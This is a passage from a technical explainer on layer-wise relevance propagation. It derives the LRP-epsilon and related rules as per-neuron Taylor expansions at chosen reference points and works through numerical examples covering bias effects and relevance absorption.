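# The LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma rules as Taylor expansions at chosen reference points

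## What are the LRP rules, and how did a Taylor expansion first justify one of them?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method that explains a single prediction of a neural network by dividing the network's output score, such as the score for the class "rooster" on a photograph, among the input pixels. Pixels that raised the score get a positive share, and under some versions of the method, pixels that lowered it get a negative one. A plot of the shares over the image is called a heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The algorithm starts at the output and passes the score back one layer at a time. At each neuron, a formula called the propagation rule determines how much goes to each of the neuron's inputs.

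There are several LRP rules, and they produce different heatmaps for the same prediction. At first their inventors had no theory for choosing among them. A few months after the original paper, five of its six authors tried to supply one. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2017) treats the backward pass as a series of small Taylor expansions, one for every neuron. This approach, deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), derives one of the commonly used rules from stated assumptions, and later accounts of the epsilon and gamma rules build on the same steps.

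### A neuron, its relevance and its messages

The networks in question consist of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units), which add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total by zero:

$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant, the bias. A neuron in the middle of such a network receives the outputs of other ReLU neurons, so its input domain (the values it can receive) contains only non-negative numbers.

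The product $a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of input $j$. If $P$ is the sum of the positive contributions and $N$ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, an active neuron has $a_k = P - N + b_k$. The running example is a neuron with input activations $a = (2, 1, 1)$, weights $w = (1, 1, -1)$ and no bias. Its contributions are 2, 1 and −1, so $P = 3$, $N = 1$ and $a_k = 2$.

The relevance $R_k$ of a neuron is the share of the explained output that the backward pass has assigned to it. For the output neuron this is simply the class score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. The part of $R_k$ that neuron $k$ passes down to input $j$ is a message, $R_{j \leftarrow k}$, and the relevance of neuron $j$ is the sum of all the messages it receives from above. Most rules aim at conservation:

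$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k$$

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's current law, which states that the current flowing into a circuit node equals the current flowing out. If conservation holds at each neuron, it holds across the whole network, so the pixel relevances add up to the class score. In practice it often holds only approximately, because biases absorb some relevance and one of the rules is designed to lose some.

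### The rules

The oldest and plainest rule is LRP-0. It splits relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k}\, R_k$$

An input gets a large share if it was strongly active and has a large weight, and an input with a negative weight gets a negative share. When $P$ and $N$ nearly cancel, the messages can be much larger than the relevance being shared. If the third activation of the example neuron were 2.9 instead of 1, the neuron's output would be 0.1, and LRP-0 would divide a relevance of 0.1 into messages of 2, 1 and −2.9. These add up to 0.1, but each is at least ten times that size.

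LRP-epsilon adds a small positive number to the denominator:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\varepsilon + \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k}\, R_k$$

The $\varepsilon$ in the denominator shrinks all the messages by the same factor, so the proportions between the inputs stay the same. Without a bias, the messages add up to $a_k/(a_k + \varepsilon)$ times $R_k$, so a strongly active neuron passes on nearly all of its relevance and a weakly active one loses most of it. Samek, Arras and colleagues describe this in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* as the absorption of relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory.

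LRP-gamma, which dates from 2019, favours the positive weights instead. Write $w^+$ for $\max(0, w)$ and $w^-$ for $\min(0, w)$:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+) + b_k + \gamma b_k^+}\, R_k$$

Every positive weight counts $1 + \gamma$ times and every negative weight counts once. At $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0 again.

LRP-alpha-beta treats the two kinds of contribution in separate sums. With non-negative activations, and leaving the bias aside, it is

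$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} - \beta\, \frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The supporting inputs together receive $\alpha R_k$, and the inhibiting inputs together receive $-\beta R_k$. The user sets the amount of negative relevance in advance, regardless of the balance of $P$ and $N$ in the neuron.

The z-plus rule is the special case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$:

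$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}\, R_k$$

The $z^+$ rule ignores inhibiting inputs and distributes all the relevance among the supporting ones. LRP-gamma approaches this rule as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. Excitation backprop, an explanation method developed separately, uses the same formula.

For the example neuron with $R_k = 2$, the rules give these messages:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
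|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | −2 | 2 |
| z-plus | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |

All five rules assign the first input twice as much relevance as the second, but the relevance they assign to the third ranges from −2 to 0. Four of the five satisfy conservation, so conservation alone does not determine the third input's relevance.

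### Expanding the whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function around a chosen reference point by a linear one. It takes the value of the function at that point and adds, for each input, the slope there times the distance moved:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The sum has one term per input, as an explanation needs. If $\tilde x$ is a root point, meaning that $f(\tilde x) = 0$, and the higher-order terms are small, then the first-order terms add up to roughly $f(x)$ and each can count as the relevance of its input. A good root point removes the detected object and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a building detector. Their root point is the input photograph with the building blurred away, so the difference $x - \tilde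 x$ contains only the building. Multiplying this difference by the gradient gives the heatmap.

The method works perfectly for a linear function without a bias, where the origin is a root point and the relevance of input $i$ is $w_i x_i$. It works badly for a deep network, first because the linear part may miss most of the function. Samek and colleagues give the example $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$. Both slopes are zero at the origin, so an expansion there assigns no relevance to either input, even at the point (2, 3), where the function equals 6. The two inputs matter only jointly, and first-order terms cannot represent that.

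The root point is also hard to find. The natural choice is the root nearest to the input, but finding it takes an iterative search that is slow on a large network and may fail because the problem is not convex. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, many roots are close to the input, but few of them look like images. Networks behave erratically on inputs even slightly outside the range of natural data (adversarial examples exploit this), and an expansion at such a point is erratic too.

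Montavon and colleagues measured how much relevance is lost. They trained a small network on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 when one of the two was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With the nearest-root expansion of the whole network, the sum of the pixel relevances differed from the output by 24.5 on average. Their search for a root stopped once the output fell below a tenth of its original value, which can explain part of the gap, but no more than a tenth of any one output. The gap was 14.7 on a network with a second layer of nonlinearity. The neuron-by-neuron method, with the rules they derived for it, had a gap of 0.0 on both networks.

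In a ReLU network without biases, a reference point is easy to find. Scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number, so one can take $\tilde x = \delta x$ and let $\delta$ shrink to zero. This point lies in the same linear region as $x$, a connected set of inputs where the network's gradient is constant, so the higher-order terms vanish. The relevance of input $i$ is then its value times the gradient, and conservation still holds. But the reference point is an almost blank image, far from the input, and Samek and colleagues attribute spurious negative relevance to this distance.

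The gradient is also noisy. In deep networks it tends to change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. Montavon and colleagues give a small example in their tutorial, using a two-layer ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. The value-times-gradient explanation is (1.01, 0) at the point (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at the point (1, 1.01). Each input changes by only 0.01 and the output stays the same, but all the relevance moves from the first input to the second. Passing the relevance back through the hidden neurons with the z-plus rule gives (0.51, 0.5) at the first point and (0.5, 0.51) at the second.

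### One expansion per neuron

DTD avoids the global expansion by working out separately, for each neuron $k$, how to divide its relevance $R_k$ among the activations just below it. In principle, $R_k$ is a function of those activations, because they determine everything computed above them, including the relevance propagated back down. But that function contains most of the network, and expanding it exactly would bring back the difficulties just described.

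So DTD replaces it with a simpler one, the relevance model. In the form that Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, gave it, the model is

$$R_k \approx a_k c_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)\, c_k$$

where $c_k$ is a positive number that stays constant when the activations below change a little. For the output neuron this is exact, with $c_k = 1$. Further down it is an assumption. The argument for it runs by induction. If the model holds for the neurons $k$ and the z-plus rule redistributes their relevance, then the relevance of a neuron $j$ one layer lower is $a_j c_j$ with

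$$c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}\, R_k$$

The activation $a_j$ appears inside $c_j$ only as one term in a sum over many neurons, itself inside another sum. This dilutes its influence, so $c_j$ should barely change when $a_j$ does. This argument is plausible but gives no bound on the error. The derivations below assume that $c_k$ stays constant through many layers, which needs separate examination.

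In the 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues also tried learning the relevance function from data. They trained a small auxiliary network, the min-max relevance model, to predict each hidden unit's relevance from the input pixels. The heatmaps looked about as good, but the fit was imperfect, so the total pixel relevance differed from the output by 6.0 on average. The version with a constant factor, which needs no training, is the one that remained in use.

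With the relevance model in place, the function to expand is a single ReLU neuron multiplied by a constant. It has two linear pieces. They meet at the hinge, the set of inputs for which $\sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k = 0$. On the inactive side the relevance is zero and there is nothing to divide. On the active side the slope in the direction of input $j$ is $w_{jk} c_k$ everywhere, and for any reference point $\tilde a$ on that side the expansion is exact:

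$$R_k = \hat R_k(\tilde a) + \sum_j (a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k$$

where $\hat R_k(\tilde a)$ is the value of the relevance model at the reference point. The message to input $j$ is the first-order term $(a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k$.

Since the slope is the same all over the active side, the position of the reference point affects the messages only through the distances $a_j - \tilde a_j$. An input that has the same value at the reference point as in the actual data gets nothing. And if $\tilde a$ lies on the hinge, the leftover $\hat R_k(\tilde a)$ is zero and the messages add up to $R_k$ exactly. (Strictly, a ReLU has no slope at the hinge itself, so one approaches it from the active side.)

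### Searching for the root along a line

The hinge contains infinitely many points. Montavon and colleagues pick one by choosing a search direction $v$ and walking from the actual activations until they hit the hinge. Write the reference point as $\tilde a = a - t v$, with $t$ the distance to walk in units of $v$. Being on the hinge means

$$\sum_i (a_i - t v_i)\, w_{ik} + b_k = 0$$

and solving for $t$ gives

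$$t = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k}{\sum_i v_i w_{ik}} = \frac{a_k}{\sum_i v_i w_{ik}}$$

The message to input $j$ is $(a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk} c_k = t\, v_j w_{jk} c_k$. Substituting $t$, and using $a_k c_k = R_k$, turns this into

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i v_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

This is the line-search formula, and every rule in the 2015 paper follows from inserting a direction $v$ into it. The constant $c_k$ and the length of $v$ have both dropped out, so the algorithm can run without knowing $c_k$. The messages sum to $R_k$ for any direction that reaches the hinge, so conservation does not determine which direction to use. In DTD, the choice depends on the input domain, on the principle that a reference point should be an input the neuron could actually receive.

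Take first a neuron that can receive any real numbers. Then every point on the hinge is admissible and the sensible choice is the nearest one. The shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which here means along the weights, so $v_j = w_{jk}$ and

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_i w_{ik}^2}\, R_k$$

This is the w-squared rule. In the example neuron, all weights have magnitude 1, so each input gets a relevance of 0.67, including the third, which inhibits the neuron. The root point is (1.33, 0.33, 1.67). The shortest way to switch the neuron off is to lower the first two activations and raise the third. Input 3 has positive relevance because its activation was not higher.

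For hidden layers the w-squared rule has a defect. The nearest root may contain negative activations, which no ReLU neuron can produce. With activations (3, 0, 1) and the same weights, the nearest root is (2.33, −0.67, 1.67), and its second entry is impossible. One could look for the nearest root among the non-negative points only, but that requires solving an optimization problem at every neuron. Montavon and colleagues settled for a direction that is easy to write down and certain to stay inside the domain. They shrink the inputs with positive weights toward zero and leave the others where they are:

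$$v_j = a_j \text{ if } w_{jk} > 0, \qquad v_j = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Then $v_j w_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}^+$, and the line-search formula becomes the z-plus rule. For the example neuron, $v = (2, 1, 0)$ and $\sum_i v_i w_{ik} = P = 3$, so $t = 2/3$. The root point is (0.67, 0.33, 1) and the messages are (1.33, 0.67, 0), as in the table above. The third message is zero because the search leaves the third input unchanged.

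The guarantee depends on the bias. At the far end of the search, with every supporting input at zero, the neuron's total is $-N + b_k$. If $b_k \leq 0$, this total cannot be positive, so the search must have reached the hinge by then. DTD therefore assumes that biases are zero or negative, although $b_k \leq N$ would be enough for a given neuron and input. If the example neuron has a bias of 2, the guarantee fails. With the first two inputs at zero, the total is 1, and the line meets the hinge only at (−0.67, −0.33, 1), which is outside the domain.

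Trained networks have positive biases. When Montavon and colleagues applied DTD to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large image classifiers, they treated a positive bias as one more supporting neuron that receives a share of the relevance. The 2017 tutorial recommends forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, but this helps little when the network to be explained is already trained.

The derivation shows that the z-plus root is admissible, but it is generally not the nearest admissible root. In the example neuron, the w-squared root is also admissible because it has no negative entries, and it is closer to the actual activations, at a distance of 1.15 against 1.49 for the z-plus root. Choosing by distance alone would therefore give the w-squared message here. The argument for z-plus is that a single formula works for every non-negative input, which is a reason of convenience as much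 as of principle. The 2016 summary itself calls the direction "not necessarily optimal".

Pixels need a third direction, because pixel values lie between a lowest value $l_i \leq 0$ and a highest value $h_i \geq 0$ and may be negative after preprocessing. The search moves each pixel with a positive weight toward $l_i$ and each pixel with a negative weight toward $h_i$. The outcome is the z-B rule for the first layer:

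$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{(x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-}{\sum_m \big[ (x_m - l_m)\, w_{mj}^+ + (x_m - h_m)\, w_{mj}^- \big]}\, R_j$$

Multiplied out, this is the LRP-0 fraction without its bias, with extra terms in the pixel limits both above and below the line.

In the supplement to the 2015 paper, setting $v = a$, so that the search moves straight toward the origin, gives LRP-0 with the bias left out of the denominator. In the example neuron, the search reaches the origin and the messages are (2, 1, −1). LRP-0 therefore already had a root point in 2015, and that point was inside the domain. However, the message of −1 violates positivity, which the paper also sought. The paper calls a heatmap consistent if it satisfies conservation and has no negative entries, and it proves consistency for the w-squared, z-plus and z-B rules. Positivity amounts to assuming that the network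 has detected no evidence against its prediction, which is a strong assumption for a classifier choosing among a thousand classes. Consistency also falls far short of determining a single rule. The paper points out that spreading the score evenly over all pixels is consistent, and so is giving the whole score to the first pixel.

### The resemblance to the epsilon and alpha-beta rules

In their introduction, Montavon and colleagues present as a main result that DTD yields rules similar to the alpha-beta and epsilon rules, with particular settings of parameters that users had previously chosen by trial and error, but only half of this claim is correct.

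When the inputs are non-negative and the biases are not positive, the z-plus rule is exactly the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The theory supports only this member of the alpha-beta family, so it does not justify $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, which people were using.

The derivation hardly matches the epsilon rule. The only link the paper draws is that the z-B rule, like the epsilon rule, has additional terms in its denominator. Those terms come from the limits on pixel values, and the paper notes that they enforce positivity, while the $\varepsilon$ of the original rule was meant to prevent division by zero. The z-B rule also has the same terms in the numerator, so its messages still add up to $R_j$, whereas the epsilon rule changes only the denominator and loses relevance. The loss can be large. In the supplement's digit experiments, the epsilon rule missed the network's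 output by 32.0 on average with $\varepsilon = 10$ on the shallow network, and by 40.4 with $\varepsilon = 3$ on the deeper one. No value of $\varepsilon$ follows from the derivation.

According to the supplement, people typically chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ to get heatmaps of the desired quality, and the best values changed with the network. Setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance on the digits. DTD heatmaps looked similar in all these settings. However, the heuristic rules produced sharper heatmaps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The supplement leaves the reason for this to future work.

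Two years later, the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues still recommended a mixture of rules. Its default is the DTD rules, but it recommends switching to $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in the hidden layers if the heatmaps are too diffuse or the user needs negative relevance. If the results are still poor, it suggests trying a wider set of rules, including the epsilon rule, which had worked well on text, and choosing the best by pixel-flipping. This test judges rules by their results, without reference to root points. It removes the most relevant features one after another and records how fast the network's score falls. A steep fall means that the heatmap found features the network depends on.

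By 2017, the z-plus rule had a derivation that assumed the relevance model and non-positive biases, while only good heatmaps supported the epsilon rule. The later table of rules by Samek and colleagues marks LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma as covered by DTD, each with its own reference point, while alpha-beta has one only at $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. The reference point for epsilon lies on the same line toward the origin that the 2015 supplement used for LRP-0.

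## At which point is the epsilon rule a Taylor expansion?

Every point on that line has the form $\tilde a = \delta a$. At $\delta = 1$ it is the vector of actual activations, and at $\delta = 0$ it is the origin. Samek and colleagues place the reference point of the epsilon rule at

$$\tilde a = \delta a, \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{a_k + \varepsilon}$$

They credit the result to a book chapter by Montavon, Binder and others, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), which also introduced the gamma rule. They state the point without deriving it, but the derivation is short.

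### From the point to the messages

On the active side of the hinge, the message to input $j$ is the distance $a_j - \tilde a_j$ times the slope $w_{jk} c_k$. With $\tilde a_j = \delta a_j$ this becomes

$$(a_j - \delta a_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k = (1 - \delta)\, a_j w_{jk}\, c_k$$

Since $1 - \delta = a_k/(a_k + \varepsilon)$, and since the relevance model sets $a_k c_k = R_k$, the right-hand side equals

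$$\frac{a_k}{a_k + \varepsilon}\, a_j w_{jk}\, c_k = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\varepsilon + a_k}\, R_k$$

For an active neuron, $a_k = \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k$, so this is the epsilon rule. The match is exact for every input and any positive $\varepsilon$, as long as the slope at $\tilde a$ is $w_{jk} c_k$. Biases can break that condition, as shown below.

The example neuron has activations (2, 1, 1), weights (1, 1, −1), no bias and an output of 2. If its relevance is also 2, then $c_k = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2$ and the reference point is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The activations differ from the reference point by 1.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Multiplying these differences by the weights gives the messages (1.6, 0.8, −0.8), which add up to 1.6. The epsilon formula gives the same messages, because it divides the contributions 2, 1 and −1 by 2.5 and multiplies them by the relevance, 2.

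As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, so does $\delta$. The reference point moves along the line to the origin, and the messages become those of LRP-0, (2, 1, −1). As $\varepsilon$ grows very large, the reference point approaches the actual activations, so the difference between them goes to 0 and all messages vanish.

The reference point is always inside the input domain. Since $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, shrinking non-negative activations by a factor of $\delta$ keeps them non-negative, and activations of zero stay zero. Finding the point requires no search or optimization.

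Each neuron has its own reference point, however. Two neurons that receive the same inputs but have different outputs have different values of $\delta$, whereas under LRP-0 they share the origin. Samek and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a small positive number, which is true only of neurons whose activation is much larger than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a neuron with an output of 10 has $\delta = 0.05$, so its reference point is close to the origin. At an output of 0.5 the point is halfway along the line, and at 0.1 it has $\delta = 0.83$, most of the way back to the data. (Samek and colleagues count closeness to the data in the rule's favour.)

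The epsilon rule therefore compares the input with zero only approximately. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes an implicit reference value of 0 to LRP-0, which is correct for a neuron without a bias. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) extends this description to the epsilon rule. That study applied the rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at every layer of a ReLU network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic convection, and found importance scores resembling the input multiplied by the gradient. With this $\varepsilon$, the reference point for a neuron with an output of 1 is at 9% of the actual activations, so zero is a fair approximation, but for a neuron with an output of 0.05 it is at 67%, so zero is a poor one. The study notes that its fairly large $\varepsilon$ damps neurons with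 small outputs.

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) prints the formula for the reference point incorrectly, as $\tilde a = \varepsilon (a_k + \varepsilon)^{-1}$ (in the present notation), without the factor $a$. Read literally, this is a single number, or a vector with the same number in every position. In the example it would be (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the messages would be (1.8, 0.8, −0.8). That is a valid expansion, but it is not the epsilon rule, which gives the first input 1.6. The other two messages agree only because those activations equal 1. An input with zero activation would also receive a message, since the printed reference point is above zero, while the epsilon rule gives such an input nothing.

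### The relevance that stays behind

At the reference point (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) the example neuron still has an output of 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. It has not switched off, so this is not a root point. A ReLU neuron without a bias scales with its inputs, so in general the relevance model gives

$$\hat R_k(\tilde a) = \delta a_k c_k = \delta R_k = \frac{\varepsilon}{a_k + \varepsilon}\, R_k$$

The relevance that the epsilon rule "absorbs" is the zero-order term of the expansion, which is the value of the function at the reference point. The messages leave this term out because they contain only the first-order terms. In the example it is 0.4, the difference between the neuron's relevance of 2 and the 1.6 that its inputs receive.

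Samek and colleagues nevertheless call the reference points of LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma all root points. For the epsilon rule, this is wrong whenever the bias is zero. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) points out that Taylor's theorem permits any reference point on the active side of a neuron. DTD prefers a root for a separate reason, which is to leave no relevance over. The epsilon rule is therefore a valid Taylor expansion but does not meet the additional requirement that DTD introduced in 2015. When Samek and colleagues discuss expanding a whole network at a point $\delta x$, they call the zero-order term "non-explainable" and let $\delta$ go to zero to remove it, whereas the epsilon rule is designed to stop short of that limit.

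Adding up the messages gives the same loss without any Taylor expansion. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) does this for a whole linear layer without biases. There the sums $z$ may be negative, so the rule gives $\varepsilon$ the same sign as $z$ to keep the denominator away from zero, and the layer as a whole loses

$$\sum_k \frac{\varepsilon}{|z_k| + \varepsilon}\, R_k$$

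The terms in this sum can cancel, because the epsilon rule produces both positive and negative relevance, and a neuron with negative relevance contributes a negative loss. Suppose two neurons each have an output of 0.5 and relevances of 1 and −1, and that $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Each passes on only half its relevance, but the total relevance stays at 0. The rule can therefore absorb a lot of relevance even when the gap between the network's output and the sum of the pixel relevances is small.

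LRP-0 without biases satisfies conservation by construction, but the epsilon rule does not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, says that LRP in general satisfies conservation by construction, although it lists the epsilon rule among the common LRP rules. *Playing the network backward* (2026) states more precisely that LRP conserves relevance except for the share that biases and stabilizers absorb.

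What does the absorption accomplish? According to Samek and colleagues, it improves the signal-to-noise ratio of the explanation. The formula for $\delta$ makes it possible to check their description of the affected contributions as weak or contradictory. The absorbed fraction depends on the neuron's output $a_k$ and on nothing else about the neuron, so without a bias only the difference between $P$ and $N$ matters. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$:

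| P | N | Output | Fraction absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.05 |

The neuron in the second row has strong inputs that almost cancel, and it loses most of its relevance, as the description suggests. The neuron in the last row also has strongly contradictory inputs, but its output is large, and it loses no more relevance than a neuron whose inputs don't conflict. So the rule suppresses contradictory inputs only when they leave little output. Samek and colleagues are more exact later in the same chapter, where they refer to neurons with weak *net* contributions.

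Even in the second row, where the messages have a small total, individual messages can still be large. This row describes the near-cancelling neuron from the previous section, with activations (2, 1, 2.9) and a relevance of 0.1. LRP-0 gave messages of 2, 1 and −2.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ they shrink to 0.33, 0.17 and −0.48. Their sum is only 0.017, but the first message is still more than three times the neuron's relevance, and the third is nearly five times that relevance in magnitude.

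The usual reason for adding $\varepsilon$ is that LRP-0 divides by a number that may be close to zero. This is less of a problem under the relevance model, because the numerator shrinks as well. $R_k/a_k$ equals $c_k$, so the LRP-0 message is $a_j w_{jk} c_k$, which stays finite however small the output is. However, LRP-0 messages jump when a neuron switches off. If the third activation of the near-cancelling neuron rises from 2.9 to 3, messages of about 2, 1 and −3 disappear all at once. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ they fade out, and at a third activation of 2.99 they are already down to 0.04, 0.02 and −0.06. They fade because, in the Taylor expansion, the reference point moves up the line toward the data as the output falls, so the distances that the messages measure go to zero.

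In this view, the messages account for the difference between the neuron's actual output and its output at the reference point. For the example neuron, this is the difference between 2 and 0.4. For a neuron with an output of 0.1, it is the difference between 0.1 and 0.083. A weak neuron gets small messages because its reference point is almost identical to its actual state. The expansion describes this suppression correctly, but Taylor's theorem gives no reason to choose a closer reference point for weak neurons than for strong ones. The reason for that choice is to make heatmaps less noisy.

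### Negative and positive biases

So far the neuron had no bias. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) names two design choices in DTD, the choice of root point and the way the bias is redistributed to the inputs, and observes that the handling of the bias is central to conservation. With the epsilon rule, the two choices are linked. At $\tilde a = \delta a$ the neuron's total before the ReLU is

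$$\sum_j \delta a_j w_{jk} + b_k = \delta (a_k - b_k) + b_k = \frac{a_k\,(\varepsilon + b_k)}{a_k + \varepsilon}$$

The neuron is active on the actual data, so $a_k$ is positive and the total has the same sign as $\varepsilon + b_k$. If the bias is negative, the reference point is on the active side only when $\varepsilon > |b_k|$, and it is on the hinge when $\varepsilon = |b_k|$. This condition does not depend on the activations, so a neuron that fails it for one input fails it for every input that activates the neuron.

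Suppose the example neuron has a bias of −1. Its output drops to 1, and its relevance is also 1 if $c_k = 1$.

| ε | Reference point | Total there | Messages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | (2, 1, −1) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | −0.33 | (1.33, 0.67, −0.67) | 1.33 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | (1.33, 0.67, 0.67) | 0.33 | (0.67, 0.33, −0.33) | 0.67 |

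With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the reference point falls on the inactive side, where the neuron's output and gradient are both zero. The zero-order term and all three first-order terms of a Taylor expansion at that point are therefore zero, so the expansion misses the whole relevance of 1. The epsilon rule distributes 1.33. An expansion gives those messages only if we drop the ReLU and extend the active linear piece past the hinge. The extended function equals −0.33 at the reference point, and adding the 1.33 recovers the relevance of 1. But a ReLU neuron cannot output −0.33, so the messages measure the distance to a state the neuron cannot be in.

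With $\varepsilon = 1$, the point (1, 0.5, 0.5) lies on the hinge. DTD always takes the slope from the active side there, which gives messages that add up to exactly 1. For this one value of $\varepsilon$, the epsilon rule expands the neuron at a root point and absorbs no relevance, because $\varepsilon = -b_k$ cancels the bias in the denominator and leaves $\sum_i a_i w_{ik}$. The result is the rule from the 2015 supplement, which is LRP-0 without the bias. For larger values of $\varepsilon$, the epsilon rule absorbs some of the relevance.

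In practice $\varepsilon$ is usually one number for a layer or a whole network, while every neuron has its own bias. Samek and colleagues write $\varepsilon_k$ in their table of rules, where $k$ indexes the neuron, so the value could differ between neurons. They require the reference point to be on the active side, but they state the epsilon point without any condition on the bias. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at every layer, the value in the Lorenz-63 study, the epsilon point is not on the active side for any neuron whose bias is below −0.1.

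A positive bias causes a different problem. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its output and relevance are 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the reference point is (0.29, 0.14, 0.14), safely on the active side, and the expansion is valid. The neuron's output there is 1.29, however, so the inputs receive only 1.71 of the 3. The general form of the zero-order term on the active side shows where the rest goes:

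$$\hat R_k(\tilde a) = \frac{\varepsilon + b_k}{a_k + \varepsilon}\, R_k$$

The $\varepsilon$ and the bias each receive a share of the relevance as if they were two more inputs, here 0.43 and 0.86 respectively, and neither passes it on. No choice of $\varepsilon$ removes this loss, because a neuron with a positive bias is still active at the origin. The line does meet the hinge at (−1, −0.5, −0.5), but a ReLU layer cannot produce negative values.

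The same test applies to LRP-0, where $\varepsilon = 0$ and the reference point is the origin. The origin is on the inactive side if the bias is negative, and on the active side but not a root if the bias is positive. It is both a root and a point where the active slope is available only if the bias is exactly zero. Sixt and Landgraf raise the negative-bias case against DTD. They read the requirement of non-positive biases as a way to make the origin a root point, and give a counterexample in which every bias is −1. The function is zero at the origin, but so is its gradient, and every input with a positive output lies in a different linear region, so the origin is not a valid reference point.

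This is correct for LRP-0, as the first row of the table shows, where the rule distributes 2 although the neuron has 1. But the counterexample does not refute the rules that DTD derives by searching along a line. That search stops at the hinge, and an inactive origin helps because it guarantees that the line from the data to the origin crosses the hinge. With a bias of −1, the search ends at (1, 0.5, 0.5), where the expansion works. The counterexample counts against rules that use the origin itself as the reference point, such as LRP-0 with the bias in its denominator.

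The guarantee for the z-plus rule requires biases that are zero or negative, but a strongly negative bias is harmful for the epsilon rule. Both conditions on the bias are certain to hold only when $b_k$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and 0, which is a narrow range if $\varepsilon$ is small.

### A different expansion that leaves epsilon out

There is another Taylor account of the epsilon rule. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, rewrite seven explanation methods, this rule among them, as ways of sharing out the terms of a Taylor expansion. Their derivation starts from the activation function $\sigma$ alone, as a function of one number, the neuron's total $y = \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k$. The baseline is the origin, where the total is $b_k$, and the quantity to share out is the change in output between the two:

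$$\sigma(y) - \sigma(b_k) = \sigma'(y) \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + T$$

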